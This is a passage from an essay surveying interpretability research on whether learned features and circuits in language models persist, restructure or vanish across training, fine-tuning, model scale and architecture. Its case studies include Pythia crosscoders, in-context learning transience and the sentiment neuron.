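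The early model's crude method worked fairly well, but later checkpoints predict differently. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked information about token frequency in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B during training. Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to plain token frequencies at step 256 and Pythia-1B's at step 128, and both moved away from them afterwards. Linear probes could still read from the activations how common a token was, even after the models had stopped predicting mainly from token frequency.

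Wang and colleagues also measured how sensitive the loss was to the directions their probes had found. In one layer of Pythia-1B, the sensitivity for token frequency peaked early, fell, and ended high. Training may therefore have continued to act on this information long after probes could first detect it. They caution that the measure does not show that a model uses a concept, so the finding shows only that the encoding persisted.

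### How long emergent features last

Using a decoder-norm cut-off of 0.3, Ge and colleagues found that most emergent features were present at more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints.

That figure is close to the maximum. Pythia's checkpoints fall at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step, so 11 of the 32 come before step 1,000. A feature that never fades is present at 21 of the 32 (66 per cent) if it forms at step 1,000, but at only 8 (25 per cent) if it forms at step 47,000. Most emergent features therefore persisted for nearly as long as they could have.

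The uneven spacing can also hide late losses. Only eight checkpoints cover the last two thirds of training. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and disappears just before the final checkpoint still has a lifetime of 20 out of 32, or 62.5 per cent, even though the finished model lacks it.

A higher cut-off would also shorten features' measured lifetimes. If a feature's norm rises to 1 and then falls to 0.4 by the end of training, the feature counts as surviving with a cut-off of 0.3 but as lost with a cut-off of 0.5. Whatever the cut-off, the model may have stopped using a feature that it still encodes.

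Features also changed direction. Ge and colleagues found that an emergent feature's directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. The direction then turned slowly, and by the end of training it was still similar to the direction just after step 1,000. The slow turning is relocation, but the sharp turn is weaker evidence of it, because an emergent feature's norm is very small before step 1,000 and its direction then may mean little.

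Some apparent losses came from the crosscoder itself, because larger dictionaries divided one feature's history among more entries. Three entries in the largest Pythia-160M dictionary all responded to long stretches of repeated text. Each appeared abruptly, lasted for a while and vanished, and their periods didn't overlap. When Ge and colleagues searched dictionaries of different sizes for entries with similar directions, they found almost exactly one active at each checkpoint after step 2,000.

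Ge and colleagues suspect that small changes in what this feature responded to caused the division, which would mean the feature persisted, perhaps with some restructuring. They describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often.

A model can also change how much it relies on the features it has. To complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are", it has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" and the points where they end. At different points in training, three of the features for these phrases each contributed the most to the right answer, so the model had learned more than one way to handle the same construction.

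### From word fragments to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues looked more directly at which features a model uses. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters each, and tested them on subject-verb agreement. On BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, after 128 million tokens of training to over 90 per cent after 4 billion, then stayed level until 286 billion. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so Ge and colleagues' turning point at step 1,000 lies between the checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens.

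For each feature, Bayazit and colleagues calculated a relative indirect effect on agreement across three checkpoints, which is the size of the effect at each checkpoint divided by the total for all three. A feature that matters equally throughout scores about 0.33 at each checkpoint. These are five of the features they found in Pythia:

| Feature | Responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
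|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4897 | The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 3852 | "man", alone or within a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 8318 | Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 6746 | Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Feature 4897 responds to words such as "elitists". Its effect fell from 0.45 at 1 billion tokens to 0.14 at the end of training. The feature persisted, because the model still used it, but it had become less important.

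Feature 3852 nearly lost its effect at 4 billion tokens but had recovered most of it by the end of training. Anyone who compared only the first two checkpoints would have counted the feature as lost. The model may have encoded "man" throughout, while another feature temporarily served the same function.

Feature 8318 is a better candidate for abandonment, though it is at least as likely that the model restructured it into narrower features. Almost all of its effect came at 4 billion tokens, when the model was already accurate, and almost none remained at the end. But the model still chose the right verb over 90 per cent of the time, so it must still have been detecting plural subjects somehow. One of the features that mattered only at the final checkpoint was for plural nouns in technical writing.

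In OLMo, Bayazit and colleagues found one feature that had an effect only at 4 billion tokens and another that had an effect only at 33 billion, and they described both as detectors of regular plural nouns. These could be two entries for a single feature that persisted, which is a further reason for caution. Their crosscoders used an L1-type penalty, and Minder and colleagues showed that crosscoders trained this way can represent one feature with separate entries.

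The overall trend was from detectors of particular words and fragments towards detectors of grammatical categories. Ge and colleagues found a similar trend when they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 emergent features. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31. One exception is OLMo's detector of nouns formed from verbs, which had its whole effect at the earliest of the three checkpoints, whereas Pythia's mattered most at the end.

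BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, shows a different kind of restructuring. After 6 billion tokens, it had a feature that detected main verbs only in English. Later it relied more on features that several languages share. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between each language's most important features had fallen slightly at 55 billion tokens but was much higher by 341 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared less with the others. Bayazit and colleagues interpret the trend as language-specific features merging into general ones. If so, the old features were narrow but tracked real grammatical categories.

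OLMo's accuracy was mostly flat after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until 3 trillion. In Pythia, many of the 100 most important features mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, while others mattered at only one. This supports the pessimist, because if two checkpoints can be equally accurate with partly different features, accuracy alone can't show that a feature is indispensable.

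How much changed is uncertain. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.03 for the model trained on 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 for the model trained on 286 billion. Part of this gap arises because the early model's loss was already high. But the reconstruction also leaves out something the final model needs, and features that seem to have vanished could be in the part left out.

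### A strategy that appears and then fades

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a user might give a model three made-up words with their meanings and then ask about one of them. A model that relies on in-weights learning instead answers from what it memorised during training.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on a task they could solve in two ways. Each input contained eight pictures of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth picture for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model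 could instead memorise the label.

To tell the strategies apart, they tested the models on inputs in which two characters were randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1. Memorized labels were no help, and guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and later fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. Earlier researchers using the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, too early to see the decline, whereas most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million.

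Making the models deeper did not prevent the decline. Wider models lost the ability more slowly, as did models that had to learn more characters. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline, at least during the runs.

At the level of behaviour, this is abandonment. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a two-layer transformer and found that much of the machinery had survived. The parts that mattered were attention heads, which bring information from one position in the input to another. While the model relied on in-context learning, the heads worked in two stages:

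1. Heads in the first layer attached to each label some information about the picture before it.
2. Heads in the second layer found the label whose picture matched the final one and copied that label to the output.

Later the first-layer heads attended to their own position instead of the previous picture. The second-layer heads still copied a label from the input, but now they picked the one that the model had memorised for that character. The final strategy was therefore a hybrid in which the model used memory to choose among the labels in the input.

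To check that the second layer had stayed the same, the researchers put its final weights into earlier checkpoints. When the checkpoints came from after the first phase of training, the combined models behaved much like the originals, including those that relied on in-context learning. The second-layer heads had persisted while the first-layer heads restructured. On data where memorising was impossible, a new model given the final second-layer weights quickly learned in context, while a model trained from scratch struggled.

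A selective realist could welcome this result, because a working part of the old strategy survived in the new one. It is less welcome to anyone who expects models to come closer to the true structure of the world as their predictions improve. Copying from a matching example works even with labels the model has never seen, and training replaced it with a less general method that doesn't. Singh and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that this is the reverse of grokking, in which a network moves from memorising its training data to a general solution after long training.

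Whether in-context learning persists depends on the training data. It persisted when Singh and colleagues (2025) made the matching example identical to the final picture, instead of another drawing of the same character. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) derived conditions on the training data under which in-context learning emerges and then disappears. They also produced similar behaviour in a full language model by training it further on selected prompts. Large language models keep their in-context learning through ordinary training, perhaps because natural text has many rare words, which are hard to memorise.

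### Fine-tuning and merging

Before releasing a model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower data or for a particular purpose. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on the same mathematical problems. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate complete worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tries to solve the problems itself and is rewarded for correct final answers.

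They used crosscoders to compare two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, with their fine-tuned versions. Most features were about equally strong before and after fine-tuning. But supervised fine-tuning added many new features and removed a noticeable number of old ones, while reinforcement learning added and removed far fewer.

The losses coincided with worse performance on other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 per cent on a test of common-sense questions before fine-tuning, 30.1 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 76.1 per cent after reinforcement learning. If losing those features helped cause the drop after supervised fine-tuning, the model had forgotten something useful. This kind of abandonment differs from the abandonment of phlogiston, because chemists did not become worse at chemistry when they gave phlogiston up.

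Shi and colleagues also found a small set of features, 50 in one model and 16 in the other, that reinforcement learning had made more active. When they artificially strengthened 16 features in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 56 per cent of the questions in one science test that previously only the reinforcement-trained model had answered correctly. The base model evidently had the means to answer these questions but had not been using it, and the features persisted through reinforcement learning while their use increased.

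These crosscoders also used an L1-type penalty, so they may overcount gained and lost features. The contrast between the two methods is more trustworthy than the counts, since both comparisons used the same tool. Some gains from fine-tuning are probably real, since Minder and colleagues' improved crosscoder still found features specific to the conversational version of Gemma 2 2B, including ones for false information and for refusing requests.

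*Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (Horn and Elliott, 2024) reports much heavier turnover. Horn and Elliott trained a one-layer model on English text and Python code, fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories, then merged the two copies by combining their weights. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder, with about 16,000 entries, for each model. They counted a feature as persisting if its activity had a correlation above 0.8 with the activity of a feature in the next model. Only 959 features from the original model persisted in either copy, and 481 of those persisted in the merged model.

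One surviving feature responded to code that assigns values to variables, which both Python and Lua have. A feature for Python's "except" clauses, which handle errors, disappeared in the Lua model. Its nearest match there had a correlation of only 0.41 and responded far more often to other things. Lua has no "except" clauses, so a detector for them would have done little to help the model predict Lua code. The model probably did abandon this feature, but because the text it had to predict had changed. The feature had tracked Python's exceptions correctly, and Python still has them.

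The total is less reliable than these two examples. Paulo and Belrose found that separate dictionaries differ even when they describe a single model, and a strict threshold counts every partial match as a loss. Horn and Elliott did find that the surviving features were often simple ones, such as detectors for punctuation and indentation.

### Early features and rejected theories

The theories on Laudan's list made successful predictions before scientists rejected them. A feature that a model drops while it still performs at chance has no such record, so losing it is more like abandoning an unconfirmed conjecture. The initialisation features at step 0 are therefore not comparable to Laudan's theories, and neither is whatever Pythia-1B used for agreement at 128 million tokens, when it chose the right verb about half the time.

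A pessimist could object that this repeats the realist's restriction to mature sciences, which Laudan thought could be empty. But a checkpoint that gets over 90 per cent of verbs right is successful whether or not its features last. By this standard, Pythia-1B was successful at agreement from 4 billion tokens onwards, so a feature it stopped using after that is a fair match for a once successful theory.

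The match is incomplete, because the features that faded after that point mostly tracked real patterns in English. Feature 8318 responded to regular plural nouns, and another that mattered only at 4 billion tokens responded to compound nouns. Training may have replaced these features with better ways to use the same information.

The fragment detectors come closer to what the pessimist needs. One of them responded to "-ans" and mattered most at 1 billion tokens. Someone who saw it help with sentences about Americans or musicians might have thought it detected groups of people, but it also responded to "vans". It helped because many words with that ending are plural, so its usefulness was poor evidence for that interpretation. However, the model was less accurate at that stage, and the feature did track a real ending that was a good clue to the right verb.

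In-context learning in the small transformers meets the standard of success more clearly, because it could solve the training task by itself. But nothing about it was false, since the labels in the input were correct and copying the matching one gave the right answer.

A feature's persistence within one training run is also limited evidence that the task favours it. Each checkpoint starts from the previous checkpoint's weights, and a fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so a feature can survive simply because nothing in training removed it. A new generation of models usually starts from random weights and has to learn every feature again, so a feature's reappearance there is better evidence that the task favours it.

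## Features and circuits in small and large language models

Comparing models of different sizes provides this better evidence because each model starts from its own random weights. The Pythia family is especially useful because its developers trained every size on the same text.

### The same task at several sizes

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, with the connections between them, that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. In the task they studied most closely, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary".

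To find the circuit, they estimated how much each connection contributes to the right answer. They then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance while the rest of the model received activations from a misleading sentence, in which Mary gives the drink. The circuit has three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Induction heads do this by recognising the start of a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
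2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to direct later heads away from John.
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John", the repeated name.

In Pythia-160M, individual heads gained and lost these roles during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, yet the model kept choosing the right name. The same thing happened in a task where the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, help with this task. The main successor head stopped promoting the next item towards the end of training, just as a head six layers later began to do so more strongly.

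To check whether the procedure had stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues scored each step separately. For the second step, for instance, they disabled the influence of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers and divided the effect by that of disabling everything that feeds the name movers. A score of 100 per cent would mean that no other input to the name movers mattered. Scores were generally above 50 per cent, and those for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads were above 70 per cent. The scores did not shift sharply when heads changed roles, and they were high in the larger models too.

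These scores test for a procedure that Tigges and colleagues had already identified in the fully trained Pythia-160M. They would not reveal a second procedure that accounts for the remainder, or one the model used before the circuit formed.

The match between sizes is also imperfect. Pythia-160M does the task without duplicate-token heads, which the larger models use. Larger models tend to have larger circuits for the same task, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size. In GPT-2, where other researchers first mapped this circuit, copy-suppression heads have the opposite effect and lower the probability of the right name.

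Still, most of the change is in which heads carry the information that John is the repeated name. The information itself persists, and so does its use in ruling him out. A realist would expect this, but the task is an easy test of realism, because such a simple problem may have few good solutions. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may show different trends.

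In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five ways parts of two models can correspond. They may do the same job, develop at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy matching regions of the space of weights. Trott tested timing and depth on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

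Such heads typically emerged around step 1,000, which is also when Ge and colleagues saw emergent features begin to form. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly the best head showed the behaviour over training. The heads' depth in the network was much less consistent. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. The result shows similar behaviour developing repeatedly from different random weights, but Trott measured only what the heads attend to, so it doesn't show that every model uses them in the same way.

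### Moving features from a small model to a larger one

Stitching covers much more of what a layer encodes than circuit studies do, since those cover only a few behaviours that researchers chose in advance. Chen and colleagues stitched together pairs of models from the same family and measured the hybrids' loss in predicting web text. A lower loss means better predictions, and a model that guessed at random among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

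| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small model's early layers, large model's late layers | Large model's early layers, small model's late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every hybrid did far better than chance, so the late layers of one model could use much of the information from the other's early layers. But every hybrid did worse than the small model alone, by only 0.01 for the first GPT-2 hybrid and by 0.76 for the first Gemma hybrid. A gap of 0.76 means that the hybrid typically gave the correct next token less than half the probability that the 2B model gave it. Either the two Gemma models encode partly different things at these layers, or they encode some of the same things in ways that an affine map can't convert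 between.

Chen and colleagues also transferred whole sparse autoencoders from small models to larger ones. They mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space, applied the autoencoder, and mapped the reconstruction back. The Gemma 2B autoencoder left 21 per cent of the variance unexplained in its own model's activations and 42 per cent in those of the 9B model. The figures were 17 and 52 per cent for the Pythia pair, and 11 and 39 per cent for GPT-2.

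Unexplained variance in the large model is information that the small model's dictionary can't describe. Its rise from 21 to 42 per cent therefore mostly reflects what the large model added or rearranged, and doesn't measure how many features were lost. Some increase is unavoidable, because the transferred dictionary can cover at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions.

A lost feature would more likely leave a transferred entry that never becomes active. Few transferred entries were inactive. The inactive share rose from 1.5 per cent in the original model to 3.5 per cent after transfer in the Gemma pair, and it fell in the Pythia pair. This is only weak evidence that features persist, because an entry can be active on the wrong inputs.

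The transferred dictionaries were also a good starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, a dictionary for the larger model that started from the transferred one needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation to reach about 90 per cent explained variance. Its entries changed direction less during training than entries that started from random directions. Many of the small model's features were therefore already close to directions that worked for the larger model.

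Chen and colleagues divided the GPT-2 features into structural and semantic ones to find out which kinds transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the meaning but keep the structure, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A structural feature, such as one for the last comma in a list, is active on both sentences, while a semantic feature, such as one for food, is active only on the first. They then compared how each feature contributed to the prediction of the next word before and after the transfer.

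Structural features mostly transferred well. Semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly, and those that transferred badly are the best candidates in any of these comparisons for features that the larger model abandoned. But Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. For example, GPT-2 small might have one feature for food where GPT-2 medium has separate features for fruit and cooked dishes. The food feature may then transfer badly, but the change would be as harmless as a wheel feature splitting into features for tyres and bicycle wheels.

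Steering experiments show how easily a failed transfer can mislead. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, or strengthen in them, to change the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma answer English prompts in another language. The table gives the share of the 9B model's answers that were in the intended language, first with a vector computed from the 9B model and then with one transferred from the 2B model.

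| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Both models can represent Greek, and the 9B model's own Greek vector works very well. The Greek result is therefore more likely due to the map between the models than to abandonment. Chen and colleagues fitted the map to web text that is mostly English, and found that vectors transferred better for languages more common in that text.

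French shows the opposite pattern. The 9B model's own vector hardly worked, but the borrowed one did. Someone who tested only the 9B model's own vector might have concluded that the model had no usable direction for French.

### Looking for a large model's features in smaller ones

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, started from the large model instead. They ran 26,074 exam questions, on subjects from physics to law, through ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 entries on the 12B model, had a language model label the entries, and kept the labels that reliably predicted when their entries were active. They then rotated each smaller model's activations to match the 12B model's as closely as possible and measured how many of the labelled concepts became active.

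Fewer than 5 per cent of the concepts were active in models below 200 million parameters. Between 160 million and 410 million the figure rose by 92.9 percentage points, to about 95 per cent, and it changed little after that. Philosophy concepts, which include an entry labelled "Virtue Ethics and Morality", rose by 82.8 points over the same interval. (These entries respond to the topic of a question. A model could have one without being able to tell right from wrong.)

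The study takes its reference dictionary from the 12B model, so it can't detect features that only the smaller models had. This biases it towards features that survive, just as using the finished model's dictionary biases a history of training.

The jump may also exaggerate what changed. The dictionary allows only one active entry per question, so a concept that comes a close second counts as inactive. The rotation may also contribute to the exaggeration. Sawmya and colleagues checked the rotation by comparing the angles between questions in each rotated model with those in the 12B model. The correlation was only 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters onwards, where the concepts appeared. CKA, by contrast, was above 0.90 even for the smallest model. A small model might therefore encode physics in a direction that the rotation failed to line up with the 12B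 model's physics entry.

Independent evidence gives some reason to suspect this. On eight classification tasks, the probes that Chen and colleagues transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Models well below 410 million parameters evidently encode a good deal of information that a linear probe can read.

### Comparing dictionaries across sizes and releases

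Lan and colleagues compared separately trained dictionaries, so neither model's features served as the reference. They used two scores. SVCCA searches for combinations of dimensions along which the paired features of two models agree. Representational similarity analysis tests whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

Paired features from one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70 on SVCCA, which measures how well they line up when a linear map can stretch the space. Randomly paired features scored 0.009. The distances between features within each model agreed only loosely across the two models, with a score of 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. Gröger and colleagues found something similar when they compared whole layers after correcting for chance.

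Lan and colleagues also found that groups of related features often matched between models. Features for emotion words in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M had an SVCCA similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairs.

The comparisons of successive releases are more directly relevant to the induction, because developers replace models with new generations as well as with larger versions. Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B have different numbers of layers and dimensions. Their similarity scores were 0.60 for features for emotion words and 0.66 for features for people and their roles. Features for countries scored 0.39, which was not reliably better than chance. A late layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored only 0.3 against the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

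All these scores cover only the pairs that passed the filter, typically about 20 per cent of all pairs and 7 per cent in the Llama comparison, so they can't show whether the other features persisted.

Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures without this filtering. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies one to a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. It classified 18,940 entries as shared and found far more exclusive to the dense model than to the mixture-of-experts model.

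These totals are hard to interpret because the relative decoder norms did not fall into three clear groups, so the cut-offs for "shared" (0.3 and 0.7) separate entries that may be very similar. The method is also biased towards finding persistence. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that a standard crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations from one dictionary, so training encourages entries that are useful for both. Minder and colleagues had found faults with the opposite effect, which make shared features look exclusive to one model. It is unclear which effect is stronger when the two models differ greatly.

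### The largest gaps in size

The largest size ratio in these studies is roughly 860 to 1, between Sawmya and colleagues' largest and smallest models. The largest model in any of them is Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters and is about 138 times the size of the model that supplied the feature.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, derived a steering vector from Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers and often interrupts it to express doubt. He trained one network to describe the model's activations in words and another to turn such descriptions back into activations. At 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to express doubt, he edited the description so that it predicted an ordinary next step. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited descriptions and those rebuilt from the originals.

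Adding this vector at paragraph breaks shortened the small model's answers. Vitenko then used affine maps to transfer it to larger Qwen3 models. On 400 mathematics questions, it reduced token use by 30 to 35 per cent at all four sizes. On harder competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size, presumably because some of the doubts were useful.

The result suggests that something related to doubt in the 1.7B model has a counterpart that the 235B model uses, but the evidence has three limits. Vitenko tuned the vector's strength separately for each model. The largest model uses only 22 billion of its parameters on any one token, so by that measure it is about 13 times the size of the small one. Finally, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains, transferring a direction tests its effect in the second model, not whether the two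 models represent the concept identically. A direction that merely encouraged the model to move on to the next step could also shorten answers, even if the larger model had divided doubt into several more specific features.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared features across 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each of 1,456 words, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, there or later in the text. They then checked whether words with similar directions in one model also have similar directions in another. Because these directions are defined by their effect on the output, the comparison reflects how models use their features more closely than most similarity scores do.

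On a version of CKA that corrects for chance agreement, the average score between model families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Much of this agreement is already present in the fixed vectors that the models use to score each word at the output, which give 0.64 on their own.

Within families, the late-layer score rose with size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. Murphy and Brostow note that Huh and colleagues linked their Platonic Representation Hypothesis to convergent realism, the position Laudan attacked. If better models kept approaching a single true structure, one might expect agreement to keep rising. The plateau doesn't support that claim, but it doesn't support pessimism either, since agreement did not fall among the larger models.

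Murphy and Brostow also transferred the directions for words from one model to another. A simple rotation achieved 92 per cent of the steering effect of the best linear map. The models came from different families but were roughly the same size, so the result shows that independently developed models learn similar features, not that features survive as models grow.

### Longer timescales and shared languages

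Other evidence concerns how features change with size, not whether they remain. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long features stay active as a model reads. An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each token separately. Theirs gives every feature a memory:

$$h_t=\lambda h_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the feature's new activity at token $t$, and $h_t$ is the value used to reconstruct the model's activations. The parameter $\lambda$ determines how much carries over from the previous token, and training sets it separately for each feature. A feature for a word ending needs almost no carryover, while a feature for the subject of a document is useful over a longer stretch of text.

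Larger models had features with longer timescales. The median $\lambda$ rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B, and the rank correlation between size and median $\lambda$ was 0.927 across ten models from three families. Even in Pythia-12B, the typical feature faded quickly. Two tokens after it was last active, about 11 per cent of its value remained ($0.338^2$), compared with 2 per cent in Pythia-160M ($0.125^2$).

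Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to keep track of long contexts, but they call their analysis initial and haven't tested this explanation. They also didn't match features between models, so it's unclear whether the same features last longer in larger models, which would be restructuring, or whether larger models keep the brief features and add slower ones. The dictionary size could also contribute to the trend. Every model's dictionary had 16,384 entries, so if a larger model has more features to fit into them, each entry may be more general and last longer.

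A larger language model can also use one feature where a smaller model has several. Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Willison (2025) notes that the paper shows similar circuits processing the same prompt in three languages. When the answer is a word for "large", for example, a concept of largeness becomes active and later parts of the model translate it into the language of the question.

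This fits what Bayazit and colleagues saw within BLOOM's training run, where features for single languages seemed to merge into general ones. But the proportion of shared features can also rise without merging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has 1,000 features and shares 200 of them between languages, or 20 per cent. A larger model that keeps all 1,000 and adds 333 shared ones would share 533 out of 1,333, or about 40 per cent. To tell merging from addition, researchers would have to check whether the larger model still uses the features specific to each language.

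*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the mix of languages in the training data and found shared representations even in models trained without English or without any dominant language. This is evidence against the view that the shared features are really English features that models reuse for other languages.

Even if features do merge, this gives the pessimist little support, since features for the English word "large" and the French word "grand" would both have tracked size. Anthropic also thinks shared features may let a model apply in one language what it learned in another, which would count as success under changed conditions.

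## Sentiment: from one neuron in 2017 to a direction in later models

All the language models compared so far are transformers, so a feature might survive from one to the next only because they share a design. Sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) allows a harder test, because researchers found a feature for it in 2017 in an older kind of network, and others have since looked for it in transformers. Sentiment is also an evaluative concept, so it is closer to moral concepts than plural nouns are.

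### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, with no labels showing which were positive. Its only task was to predict the next byte of text, which in English is usually one character. The network was recurrent, meaning that it processed the text one step at a time and kept information from earlier steps in a running state of 4,096 units.

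Radford and colleagues then ran IMDB film reviews through the trained network and fitted a simple classifier to its state at the end of each review. The classifier got 92.88 per cent of the reviews right using all 4,096 units, while a threshold on a single unit got 92.30 per cent. They concluded that this unit contained almost all the network's information about sentiment.

The unit also influenced what the network wrote. With the unit held at 1, the network generated positive reviews, and with it held at −1, the network generated mostly negative ones.

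The classifier did nearly as well with this unit alone, but the other 4,095 units could have held the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by deleting the unit and training a new classifier on the rest. Accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28 to 91.77 per cent. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, it rose from 91.76 to 91.87 per cent. They also drew 100 units at random a thousand times, and most of these sets did better on the Treebank than the sentiment neuron alone.

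When Donnelly and Roegiest trained a similar network, it also developed a strong sentiment unit, but with the opposite sign. The feature was evidently not an accident of one training run, although which sign meant "positive" was arbitrary.

They also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank test sentence cut the classifier's accuracy to 52 per cent, little better than guessing, because the network's final state depended too heavily on the most recent words. A classifier that used the network's average state over the whole sentence still got 89 per cent right. Radford and colleagues had described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is narrower than the sentiment of a whole review.

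### The same distinction in transformers

*Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (2018) compares a recurrent network of this type with a transformer trained on the same large set of Amazon reviews. The transformer generally did better, especially when fine-tuned to tell several emotions apart. Since transformers were a better-performing successor, a pessimist might expect them to have dropped the old feature.

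Later models seem to have kept the sentiment feature. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and negative counterparts. They tried five methods. The simplest subtracts the average activations for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. Another divides the activations into two groups without using labels. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five resulting directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

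A neuron is also a direction, the one along which only that unit's value changes, so the step from a neuron to a direction is smaller than it sounds. If both represent the same content, only the feature's location has changed.

Negation is one way to test what the sentiment direction represents. "Doubt" is usually a negative word, but "Don't doubt it" is encouraging. Tigges and colleagues found that in most of their 27 examples of this kind, the word's position along the direction had flipped by the tenth layer of GPT-2 small. The direction therefore tracks more than the usual connotations of single words.

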